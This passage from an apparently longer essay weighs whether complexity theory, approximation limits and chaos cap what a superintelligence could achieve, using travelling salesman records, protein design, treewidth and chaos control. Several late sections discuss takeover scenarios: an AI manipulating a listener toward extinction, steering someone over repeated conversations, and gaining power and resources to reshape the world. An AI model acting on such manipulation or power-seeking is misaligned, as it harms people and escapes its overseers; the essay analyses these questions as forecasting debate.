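Trade-offs are a better objection than the theorem, because they exist in engineering as well as in biology. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that the trade-offs which constrain human thought need not limit machines. A brain has a fixed supply of energy and space, so improving one ability may require weakening another. A computer's owner can add a second specialist program without removing the first. The AI systems that Kelly and Chollet had in mind in 2017 each did one thing, but a single language model can now write software, translate between languages and prove new theorems.

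### The record of human evolution

None of this shows that further intelligence would be easy to produce. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for evidence about that in human evolution. He argues that if each step up in intelligence took exponentially more work than the last, as a sceptic might expect, evolution should have needed something like ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.

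Our ancestors' average brain volume rose from about 450 to 900 cubic centimetres in a little over two million years, and then to about 1,350 in a little under two million. The second increase therefore took slightly less time than the first. A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres, so ours is between three and four times as large. That difference is modest compared with the difference in what the two species can do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra intelligence always brings tiny rewards.

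Yudkowsky admits that this version of the argument is "incredibly oversimplified". Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much work evolution did, since selection for intelligence may have been stronger in the later period. Brain volume is also a poor measure of intelligence. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and *Homo sapiens* spent most of its history making stone tools.

A sceptic could also attribute most of the human brain's advantage to language, which lets each generation build on what the last one learned. If that advantage came from crossing a single threshold, a brain four times larger than ours might bring no comparable gain. Yudkowsky would need evidence of another threshold, or of steady gains without one, and the fossil record can't provide it because it goes no further than humans.

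The selection effect that concerned Shulman and Bostrom also applies here. Any species that studies its own origins will find a line of ancestors in which intelligence kept rising, not the many lines in which it stalled. The record is therefore better evidence that large gains below the human level were possible than that they were easy, and it contains no direct evidence about higher levels.

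## Answering an easier question

A sceptic can accept that evolution left plenty of room above human intelligence but expect extra intelligence to be wasted because the important problems are too hard for any mind. The simplification reply is that an agent rarely needs to solve a hard problem exactly as a mathematician would state it. A parcel company, for example, can settle for a nearly shortest route.

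In this version of the reply, the agent keeps its goal but changes what counts as an answer. (It could also change the world so that the problem goes away, which *Making the world easier to predict and control* discusses.) This helps much more with some problems than with others, and the travelling salesman problem is one of the most favourable cases.

### Real maps are easier than the worst maps

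Newspapers regularly report that even tiny travelling salesman problems are beyond today's computers. The University of Waterloo, which tracks records for solving the problem, quotes a claim in the *Washington Post* that a laptop would take 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. The claim assumes that the laptop must check every possible tour. An ordinary iMac found the shortest tour of 10,000 stars, and proved that it was the shortest, in under 27 minutes, according to the university's *10,000 stars*.

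The iMac was running a program called Concorde, which starts with an easier problem in which a tour may use a fraction of a link between two places. The only rule is that the links at each place add up to two, one to arrive and one to leave. Every real tour obeys that rule, so the length of the best answer to the easier problem is a lower bound, meaning that no real tour can be shorter.

Suppose six villages form two groups of three. Roads within a group are 1 kilometre long, and roads between the groups are 10 kilometres long. The easier problem has an answer of 6 kilometres, which goes round each group separately. Concorde then excludes this answer by adding a rule that at least two links must join the groups. This raises the lower bound to 24 kilometres. A real tour of that length exists, so it must be the shortest.

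When new rules stop helping, Concorde picks a link and splits the problem into two pieces, one for tours that use the link and one for tours that don't. It can discard a piece once that piece's lower bound is longer than a known tour. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially. But 2,121 pieces were enough for a map of 81,998 bars in South Korea, where the number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

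| Stops | Map | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | US cities | Exact (1954) |
| 85,900 | Points on a computer chip | Exact (2006) |
| 49,687 | British pubs | Exact (2018), after 250 years of processor time |
| 81,998 | South Korean bars | Exact (2025), after 44 years of processor time |
| 109,399 | Stars | Exact, after 128 days of processor time |
| 1,904,711 | Towns and villages worldwide | Within 0.0471 per cent (2025) |
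| 2,079,471 | Stars | Within 0.00074 per cent (2020) |
| 1,331,906,450 | Stars | Within 0.38 per cent |

The 85,900-point problem came from chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The Korean tour is now the largest exact solution on a road map. The University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* presents its star tour as the largest of any kind, but reports that the pub tour was much harder, taking about 700 times as much processor time with fewer than half as many stops. So the number of stops is a poor guide to how hard a problem will be, which is a problem for an argument based entirely on how difficulty grows with size.

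Success on one map also doesn't guarantee success on the next. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* raises the possibility that the researchers' methods worked on the Korean bars by luck, since the British pubs had needed 557,271 pieces.

More realistic problems can be harder too. A parcel company, for example, has several vans that can each carry only so much. CVRPLib's *Best Known Solution Challenge* describes a standard set of 100 problems of this kind, each with between 100 and 1,000 customers. Researchers have proved that a solution is optimal for only 61 of them. Most of the best solutions found for the other 39 are probably optimal too, so the company would mainly lack proof.

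### Nearly the shortest route

In the Korean computation, finding the shortest route was far easier than proving that it was the shortest. Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University in Denmark, received the table of distances on 10 December 2024. His program uses heuristics, which don't guarantee the shortest tour. Within an hour it had found a tour less than 0.1 per cent longer than the shortest. It found the shortest the next day, but nobody knew that until about two months later. Nearly all of the 44 years of processor time went into the proof, and a company that only needed a route could have stopped after the first hour.

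For the world map, nobody has a proof, but the gap is tiny. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, Yuichi Nagata found the current best tour in October 2025. It is 7.5 million kilometres long, and at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest. (The figure of 0.0474 per cent that *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives for 2007 combines a lower bound from that year with a tour from 2011. In 2007 the gap was about 0.067 per cent.)

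These are results for particular maps. Theorists also look for methods that guarantee a good tour on every map, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Nicos Christofides found the classic one in 1976. It works like this:

1. Find the cheapest network of roads that connects all the places. This costs less than the shortest tour, because a tour with one road removed is also a connected network.
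2. Some places now have an odd number of roads. Join these places in pairs as cheaply as possible. This costs at most half as much as the shortest tour, because a tour through just these places contains two different ways to pair them up, and the cheaper way uses no more than half of its length.
3. Every place now has an even number of roads, so a driver can travel along each road exactly once and return to the start. Skip any place already visited.

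The resulting tour is at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest one. Nobody improved on this guarantee for decades. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) gives the improved ratio as 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶. If the shortest tour were as long as the observable universe is wide, this would lower the maximum length by about a nanometre.

Such guarantees have a limit. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) proved in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* that it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within a factor of 111/110 (about 0.9 per cent) of the shortest. Their proof starts from a puzzle in which each condition requires the sum of three unknown bits to be odd or even. Satisfying many more than half of the conditions is NP-hard, even when nearly all of them can hold at once. The proof turns each condition into a gadget, a small network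 of roads that a tour can cross by a short route only if the condition holds. A method that found good enough tours on the resulting maps would therefore solve the puzzle.

The best known tour of the world map is about 19 times closer to the shortest than this limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns maps made of gadgets, unlike the world map. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed that for points on a flat map with straight-line distances, a polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest, however small.

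### Luck, special cases and the choice of problem

Randomness also helps, though less than the other simplifications. Helsgaun obtained the best Korean tour by merging 47 tours from his program. Three independent runs then produced tours of exactly the same length, which was a good reason to trust the answer before it was proved. *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (2026) recounts that the method that beat Christofides's guarantee also uses randomness. But most theorists doubt that random choices could make NP-hard problems easy in the worst case.

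A specialised method can solve some cases of a hard problem quickly and exactly. In 1983 Donald Ratliff and Arnon Rosenthal studied the routes of workers who collect goods in a rectangular warehouse with parallel aisles. This is a travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard in general, but the layout leaves only a few sensible ways to pass through each aisle. They found a method that always gives the shortest route, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of aisles.

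Sometimes an agent can also choose which case of a problem to solve. A sales representative who needs ten new customers from a thousand prospects can pick ten along the same road, which makes the best route obvious.

Nagda and colleagues used the same trick elsewhere in their work, where they needed networks that contain an unusually large group of points with no links between them. The known methods for finding the largest such group in a given network take exponential time. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results, built each network together with a large group of this kind, so nobody had to search for the group afterwards. One of the networks has 163 points, 74 of them in the group. Sampling networks at random was enough to reproduce earlier researchers' smaller examples, but it doesn't work at that size.

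People can answer easier questions too, so none of this yet gives a superintelligence an advantage over them. The best known tour of the world map is about 7.5 million kilometres long, and nobody could shorten it by more than about 3,500 kilometres. In the 14 years after October 2011, researchers shortened it by only 22 kilometres. A superintelligence would gain much more only on problems with good shortcuts that people have not found.

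### Problems that resist approximation

Walsh's objection is that some problems have no good shortcuts. Complexity theorists have proved results of this kind, and 3-SAT provides a famous one.

Of the eight ways to set the three variables in a 3-SAT condition, only one breaks it. Setting every variable by coin toss therefore gives each condition a 7/8 chance of holding, so a puzzle with 8,000 conditions will have 7,000 satisfied on average. A simple method guarantees at least that many. It goes through the variables one at a time and chooses the value that leaves the higher average, assuming coin tosses for the rest. The average never falls, so the final number can't be below 7,000.

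In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing to satisfy any fixed share above 7/8 of the conditions, such as 88 per cent, is NP-hard, even for puzzles in which some setting satisfies every condition. Unless P = NP, no fast method can do this, so in the worst case a superintelligence could not quickly do much better than tossing coins.

Other problems are harder to approximate. One is finding the maximum clique, the largest group of people in a crowd of n who all know one another. Picking any one person gives a group at most n times too small. Håstad, and later David Zuckerman, proved that guaranteeing an answer within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any fixed ε above zero. In terms of growth rates, the best guarantee from a fast algorithm is therefore hardly better than picking one person.

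| Problem | A fast method can guarantee | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman (no detour shorter than the direct way) | A tour at most 50 per cent too long | A tour at most 0.9 per cent too long |
| Dividing a network into four groups with as many links as possible between them | At least 75 per cent of the best | More than 98.7 per cent of the best |
| 3-SAT, when all conditions can hold | 87.5 per cent of the conditions | Any fixed share above 87.5 per cent |
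| Maximum clique | Almost nothing | Within a factor of n^(1−ε) |

The loss from a limit on approximation is therefore small in some problems and nearly total in others. It also depends on how useful a partial answer is. A delivery route that is 1 per cent too long is almost as good as the best one, but a bridge that meets 7/8 of its safety conditions may fall down.

More limits would follow from the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It states that even estimating the best possible score in a certain kind of puzzle is NP-hard. If it holds and P ≠ NP, many other important problems have no good approximation in polynomial time, according to Discopal's *Unique games conjecture*. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method by Michel Goemans and David Williamson guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best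 division, and under the same assumptions no fast method can guarantee more. But the conjecture, like ETH, is unproven, so a sceptic who relies on it takes the same risk.

### Does approximation explain how people think?

Psychologists have had a similar dispute. Some describe perception and reasoning as a search for the most probable explanation of what a person observes. Finding that explanation is NP-hard in general. If a patient could have any combination of 30 illnesses, a doctor would have about a billion possibilities to consider. Supporters of this view often answer that the brain only approximates.

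Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that settling for an approximate explanation doesn't help, because finding one is intractable too. An approximate diagnosis can be close to the best one in its probability or in the illnesses it lists. Suppose the most probable diagnosis has a probability of 31 per cent and a completely different one has 30 per cent. The second is nearly as probable but would lead to the wrong treatment. They found that the general problem stays hard for both kinds of closeness.

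Their argument is a good reply to anyone who says only that "the brain approximates", because an explanation also has to identify what makes the approximation possible. They recommend looking for features of real situations that make the calculation easy, such as causes that interact only in small groups. This is also a simplification, but it restricts the inputs instead of the accuracy of the answer.

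### What it would take to rule something out

The usual reply to Håstad's theorem and the clique results is that they too concern the worst case. The hard 3-SAT puzzles come from translating other hard problems into conditions, much as the hard maps come from gadgets. On many of the puzzles engineers face, ordinary programs satisfy every condition, not just 7/8 of them.

This reply is right about the theorems, but it doesn't prove that typical cases are easy. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a crowd of a million know each other. The largest group of mutual acquaintances will have about 33 members. A method that simply adds people one at a time finds a group of about 20. In 1976 Richard Karp asked for a fast method that does substantially better, and decades of human effort failed to produce one. These crowds aren't contrived, but they are random, and real social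 networks have a lot of structure that a method could use.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this to forecasts about superintelligence. A superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess, for example, but it can still play very well. To show that some valuable feat is out of reach, a sceptic would need a hard problem that also has no good approximate solution. Genewein and colleagues think theorists understand much less about such problems than about hardness in general.

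They also suspect that, for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it. In data compression, for example, every string of data has a shortest program that prints it exactly, and any shorter program can at best print something similar. No general method can predict how similar the output of the best program of each length will be, so one has to run the programs, starting with the shortest. They therefore recommend forecasting mainly from measurements, such as how the performance of AI models has improved with computing power. Such forecasts have often, but not always, worked well.

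Theorists have proved many limits on approximation since the 1990s, but none for the cases that come up in medicine, engineering or war. Until they do, complexity theory can't show which useful feats are impossible. It also can't guarantee that a good approximation exists.

### Protein folding and protein design

Protein folding tests the reply on a problem that sceptics chose. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Naam wrote that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult.

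He is right in simplified models, at least if P ≠ NP. A common model places the chain on a grid and divides its amino acids into those that avoid water and those that don't. The best fold puts as many of the water-avoiding amino acids as possible next to each other. In 1998 Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved that finding this fold is NP-hard on a flat grid, and Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for a three-dimensional grid.

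Many real proteins fold in less than a second, even though a protein chain has far too many possible shapes for all of them to be sampled in that time. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. The likely explanation is natural selection. A chain whose best shape is very hard to reach would often get stuck in a wrong one, and a cell that depended on it would do badly. So evolution has mostly kept proteins that fold easily, and the proteins biologists study are far from the worst case.

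In 1981 the engineer K. Eric Drexler pointed out that a protein designer has even more freedom. The designer can choose from about 10¹³⁰ chains of 100 amino acids and needs only one that folds predictably and does the job, while a biologist who wants to know the shape of a natural protein has to take the chain as it is. Designing proteins therefore doesn't require a method that can predict how every natural protein folds.

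The biologist's problem also turned out to be easier than the theorems might suggest. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test with errors of about the width of an atom. It learned from the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, and it compared each protein with its relatives in other species. It isn't guaranteed to work on arbitrary chains, and it is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. But scientists had worked on the problem for about 50 years without finding a shortcut this good. People designed AlphaFold, but the shortcut came from training, so this is some evidence that machines can find useful approximations that people have missed.

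By 2026 general-purpose language models could design proteins too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that work out a protein's structure by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, and the protein company Onava made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

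凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) points out that this rate is below the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. However, the two tests used different sets of targets. The OpenAI models did better when they started from proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) attached to their targets.

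A designer can tolerate a low success rate because one working protein is enough. If each design independently has a 10.9 per cent chance of working, testing 20 gives a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The target with a single success would need many more designs.

The results fit Drexler's argument well, since OpenAI's models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its chain of amino acids. But the test of small proteins still involved some prediction, because specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to make, partly by predicting how they would fold. Attaching to a target is only the first requirement for a drug, and oaoage notes that tests of stability, biological activity and safety come later.

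## Making the world easier to predict and control

Early warehouse robots were much worse than people at seeing where the shelves were in an unfamiliar warehouse and avoiding workers. Their makers put white lines or barcode labels on the floor so that a robot could find its position by reading the nearest label, which was cheaper than spending years improving robot vision. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses this example to illustrate the second form of the simplification reply, in which an agent changes the world so that the hard problem does not arise. This differs from accepting an approximate route, which leaves the map unchanged.

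### Fitting the world to the agent

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. A dishwasher can be much simpler than an android that washes up at a sink, because engineers have put it inside a box where the racks and water jets suit each other. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi argues that machines with no understanding succeed largely because people keep adapting more of the world to them. This is now less true of AI, because language models can handle text that nobody prepared for them. Floridi also warns that people may end up adapting their own lives to the machines.

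AI researchers worked on a similar idea in the 1990s. Hammond and Converse (1991) pointed out in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities in the world as well as look for them. Most work on learning had assumed that an agent looks for regularities that already exist. Hammond and Converse developed the theory further with Joshua Grass in *The stabilization of environments* (1995).

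A cook can make a kitchen more predictable by always putting the knife back in the same drawer. Suppose there are ten drawers and each takes two seconds to open. A cook who leaves the knife in a random drawer will open 5.5 drawers on average to find it, which takes 11 seconds. A tidy cook opens one drawer but spends, say, five seconds putting the knife back, for a total of seven seconds. If each drawer took only one second to open, the untidy cook would be slightly faster. *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990) discusses trade-offs of this kind and strategies for stabilizing different parts of an agent's surroundings.

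A stable environment also lets a simpler machine do the same job. Ian Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* presents a way to analyse this, in which each fact about the environment lets the designer replace one mechanism with a more efficient one. His robot Polly, which gave tours of a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relied on the plain carpet there. Because the carpet had no pattern, Polly could treat anything with visible texture as an obstacle and didn't have to recognise chairs or people. The shortcut would have failed on patterned carpet, but anyone who wanted such a robot to work elsewhere could lay plain carpet.

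### Why fewer connections make a problem easier

An agent can make a problem much easier to solve by rearranging it. Suppose a manager has to make 60 yes-or-no choices, and each affects how well all the others turn out. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 37 years to check them all. Now suppose the manager reorganises the business into ten independent departments with six choices each. Each department has 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the computer can check all 640 in less than a microsecond.

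The departments don't have to be completely independent. Suppose the 60 choices form a chain, in which each affects only the next. The manager can start at one end and work out the better first choice for each possible second choice, write down the two results, and move on to the next pair without considering the first choice again. The 59 pairs have four combinations each, so 236 checks are enough.

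Computer scientists measure how entangled a problem is by its treewidth. To calculate it, they put the choices into overlapping bags and join the bags into a tree, following two rules. Any two choices that affect each other must share at least one bag, and all the bags that contain a given choice must be connected. The width of the arrangement is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. With n yes-or-no choices and a treewidth of w, a method that works through the tree one bag at a time takes roughly

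n · 2^(w + 1)

steps. The number of choices matters much less than how entangled they are.

| How 60 choices affect each other | Treewidth | Combinations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice affects every other | 59 | About 10¹⁸ |
| Ten separate groups of six | 5 | 640 |
| The same ten groups in a row, with one link between neighbours | 5 | 676 |
| A single chain | 1 | 236 |

Many NP-hard problems become easy when the treewidth is low. In 1990 Bruno Courcelle proved that, for a large family of network problems, the running time then grows only in proportion to the size of the network. (The proof allows constant factors that are far too large for practical use, though specialised methods often do much better.)

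The fast method for warehouse routes in *Answering an easier question* works for this reason. A warehouse with parallel aisles and a passage at each end has a very low treewidth, however many aisles it has, so an architect who chooses that layout spares the workers a hard travelling salesman problem. Extra passages across the aisles shorten some walks but raise the treewidth, and the work of finding the best route grows exponentially with the number of passages.

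Shipping containers had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Dockers used to fit differently shaped barrels, sacks and crates into one hold, where the position of each item limited where the others could go. With containers, each customer packs one box, and the crew only has to arrange identical boxes. In *The Box*, the economist Marc Levinson says loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton in 1956, compared with about 16 cents for the first container ship. Most of the saving came from using less labour rather than from simpler planning, but the machines that replaced the labour also depended on every box having the same shape.

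Containers waste some space, and independent departments may miss opportunities to help each other. Checking 640 combinations finds the best plan for the reorganised business, but that plan may be worse than the best plan for the original business. Nobody could have found the original business's best plan, so it is fairer to compare the new plan with the best one the manager could have found before the change.

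### How far ahead anyone can predict

Some events are hard to predict even when the rules are simple and the calculations are quick. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two situations that look identical at first soon turn out quite differently. If the first measurement is wrong by δ, the error after time t is about δ · e^(λt). A forecast that is useful until its error reaches Δ therefore lasts for

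T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the prediction horizon, δ is the initial error, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast errors grow, so they double in about 0.69/λ.

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements extend it little. A thousandfold improvement adds only about ten doubling times, since doubling an error ten times multiplies it by 1,024. If errors double every second, that is about ten more seconds of forecast. Similarly, when a method takes 2ⁿ steps, much faster hardware lets it solve only slightly larger problems.

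Even this may be too optimistic for the atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small details, such as the position of a cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as the position of a storm. Each improvement in the measurements would then extend the forecast by less than the one before, and no instrument could extend it past a fixed limit. Meteorologists have often put that limit at about two weeks. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim found that a machine-learning model could make useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead, but only after they had used the weather that followed to correct the starting conditions, which real forecasters can't do. The limit may therefore be further away than meteorologists thought.

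### The argument from pinball

In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts published a series of articles that used chaos to argue for limits on superintelligence. One of them, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), explains that a task can leave little room to outperform humans, either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that no mind could do it well. The article argues that predicting a chaotic system more than a short time ahead is the second kind of task.

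Their main example is a simplified pinball machine. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between discs is 5 centimetres. If two balls travel side by side a tiny distance apart, they hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. When the balls reach the next disc, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

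2L/R = 5

An error the width of an atom in the ball's starting position grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Better instruments wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics implies that measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 centimetres |
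|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
| A millionth of a millimetre | 10.4 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

Unlike the versions based on complexity theory, this version of the limit argument doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP, and it concerns ordinary bounces instead of contrived worst cases. An approximate answer doesn't help much, because a forecast that is nearly right at one bounce may be completely wrong a few bounces later.

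The argument does rule out some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events, which nobody else could foresee, ending with tiny factories able to kill everyone. No mind could plan this, because it would require predicting many chaotic steps in advance.

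Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. London will almost certainly be warmer in July than in January, although nobody can forecast its weather on a particular day months ahead. Heninger and Johnson accept that the averages of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, although in some systems the averages change chaotically too. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's lists of reliable and unreliable experts, which put weather forecasters among the reliable and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the unreliable. Weather forecasters deal with a chaotic system, but they make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether it was right.

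### Why a trapped ball resets the error

Heninger explains that expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper rather than try to predict 12 bounces. They then aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back to the flippers. Once the ball is at rest in a known place, the errors from earlier shots no longer matter. In the formula, δ returns to its original value, and the player only has to predict the next shot.

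By the same calculation as before, a player who can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces without further contact. But if the player can catch the ball and aim again after every three bounces, the error grows only to 1.25 centimetres before each reset, and play can go on for ever. A machine with atomic precision that could only watch the ball would lose track of it after 12 bounces.

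Heninger sees expert play as consistent with his argument, because the experts score by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. But this makes the limit much less useful to a sceptic, because it applies to how far ahead anyone can predict the ball, and a player can get a high score without predicting that far. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* also appeared, makes the same objection. People respond to chaotic weather partly by forecasting it better, but also by finding ways to cope with whatever comes, so the commenter doesn't think the argument shows "a useful limit on what a superintelligence can do".

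A player who cared only about the score could also break the rules. Comments on the forum's copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* suggest moving the ball with a magnet, blocking the gap between the flippers or opening the back of the machine to change its settings.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

*Complexity no Bar to AI* supports this reply with a slogan attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and "all processes that are unstable we shall control." The wording comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture von Neumann gave on the weather in about 1950, and may not be von Neumann's own. Von Neumann hoped that aircraft could stop a hurricane before it formed by releasing smoke in the right places to warm or cool the air. He expected weather control to be routine by the 1960s.

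The best-known slogan for the reply comes from Dyson, who thought von Neumann was wrong. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) quotes him arguing that a small push to a chaotic system produces only another chaotic motion, never a stable one.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that small pushes can control a chaotic system if they come at the right moments. Such a system usually contains infinitely many regular patterns that it could repeat for ever, but they are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system comes close to them but never stays. A controller can wait until the system approaches one of these patterns and then keep it there with tiny corrections.

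Dubé and Després illustrate this with the logistic map, which biologists use as a simple model of a population. If x is this year's population as a share of the maximum, next year's is

x(next) = r · x · (1 − x)

where r is the growth rate. When r is 3.8, the population changes chaotically from year to year. A population of exactly 0.7368 (to four decimal places) would stay the same, but any small deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Control works as follows:

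1. Wait until the population happens to come very close to 0.7368. Suppose it is 0.0001 too high. Without any correction, this error would grow a thousandfold in about 12 years.
2. Raise the growth rate from 3.8 to 3.8009 for one year. The next population is then almost exactly 0.7368.
3. Measure again each year and make another small correction if necessary.

Dubé and Després simulated this without changing r by more than 0.1 per cent. They also made the population repeat cycles of 2, 4, 5 and 7 years, and held each for 2,000 steps. A small correction can have a large effect because of the same sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict. Ott and colleagues add that a controller doesn't need the system's equations, since past measurements can supply the necessary information.

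This approach has two main drawbacks. The controller may have to wait a long time for the system to approach the desired pattern, and in the method of Ott and colleagues, halving the largest allowed correction more than doubles the average wait. Random disturbances can also knock the system out of the pattern, and the controller then has to wait again. In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) shortened the wait by using small pushes to steer a real chaotic system to the state they wanted.

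NASA had already used the idea in space. In the early 1980s, its ISEE-3 spacecraft had little fuel left and was near a point where the pulls of the Earth and the Sun balance. Small changes in speed there lead to very different paths, so engineers could send it past the Moon several times and on to a comet, which it reached in 1985.

This method has achieved von Neumann's dream for a few laboratory systems, but not for the weather, although Dubé and Després declare that the dream "had become reality". The laboratory systems had only a few important variables, which the researchers could measure easily, while the atmosphere has an enormous number.

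### Speed in place of foresight

A controller that reacts quickly does not need to predict far ahead. If it makes a correction in the time an error takes to double, its measurements can be wrong by half the largest acceptable error. If it waits ten times as long, they have to be about 500 times more precise. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* gives the example of tokamaks, which hold hot gas in a magnetic field for nuclear fusion research. The gas is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple control systems keep it in place. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled a tokamak by adjusting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Tokamaks still sometimes lose control of the gas.

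Engineers have also proved how much information control requires. To keep a simple unstable system within bounds, a controller must receive new information at least as fast as growing errors make its old information useless. If errors grow fivefold at each bounce, the controller needs about 2.3 bits per bounce. Predicting 12 bounces ahead requires 12 times as much, about 28 bits, all in the first measurement, whereas a controller can collect its information bounce by bounce.

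This gives machines an advantage that approximation alone did not. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, while a computer can react thousands of times faster. Even a machine no better than people at long-term prediction could control systems that change too fast for us to control.

But the controller must stay in contact with the system. Another commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that a chaotic system stops following instructions once the controller loses its connection. An AI that could speak to someone only once could not reliably steer that person's life for years. It could do much more in a long series of conversations, since each reply would show how the last message had gone. (People may also notice and resist, which *Problems an agent cannot simplify* discusses.)

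How much a superintelligence could gain also depends on how much predictable structure in the world people have yet to find. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all of it. The sceptic would also have to allow for the progress that people are likely to make. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that a lot is left to find.

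### Finding a simplification can be hard too

An agent that wants to simplify a problem must first work out which change would help. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018), Maria Otworowska, van Rooij and colleagues proved that finding a good set of simple rules of thumb for a given environment is NP-hard. Rich and colleagues later made a similar argument about evolved decision mechanisms.

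The reorganised business has the same problem. Suppose the manager wants to fix some of the 60 choices by decree so that none of the remaining choices affect each other. Finding the smallest number of choices to fix is the vertex cover problem, one of 21 problems that Richard Karp showed to be NP-hard in 1972, so finding the best way to avoid a hard problem is itself hard in the worst case.

But the manager doesn't need the best way. A simple method is to find any two open choices that affect each other, settle both, and repeat until no such pair is left. This never settles more than twice as many choices as necessary. If 10 would have been enough, the manager settles at most 20 and can then make the other choices one at a time. Otworowska's theorem is likewise about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it refutes the claim that an agent can always find a good simplification quickly, but it doesn't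 show that good simplifications are rare or hard to find in practice. For example, people found the shipping container without a method that works for every possible kind of cargo.

### Changing the world takes power

The reply that an agent can simplify its surroundings often assumes that it already has the money, equipment or authority to do so. A robot, for example, can't put labels on a floor it isn't allowed to enter. In an argument about whether a superintelligence could gain power, this assumption may be the point in dispute. An AI without such resources would first have to get them in the world as it is, before it could simplify any of the hard problems there.

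An average hurricane releases heat at about 200 times the world's electricity generating capacity, according to an estimate by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Nobody could stop one by force, so controlling one would require von Neumann's small, well-aimed pushes.

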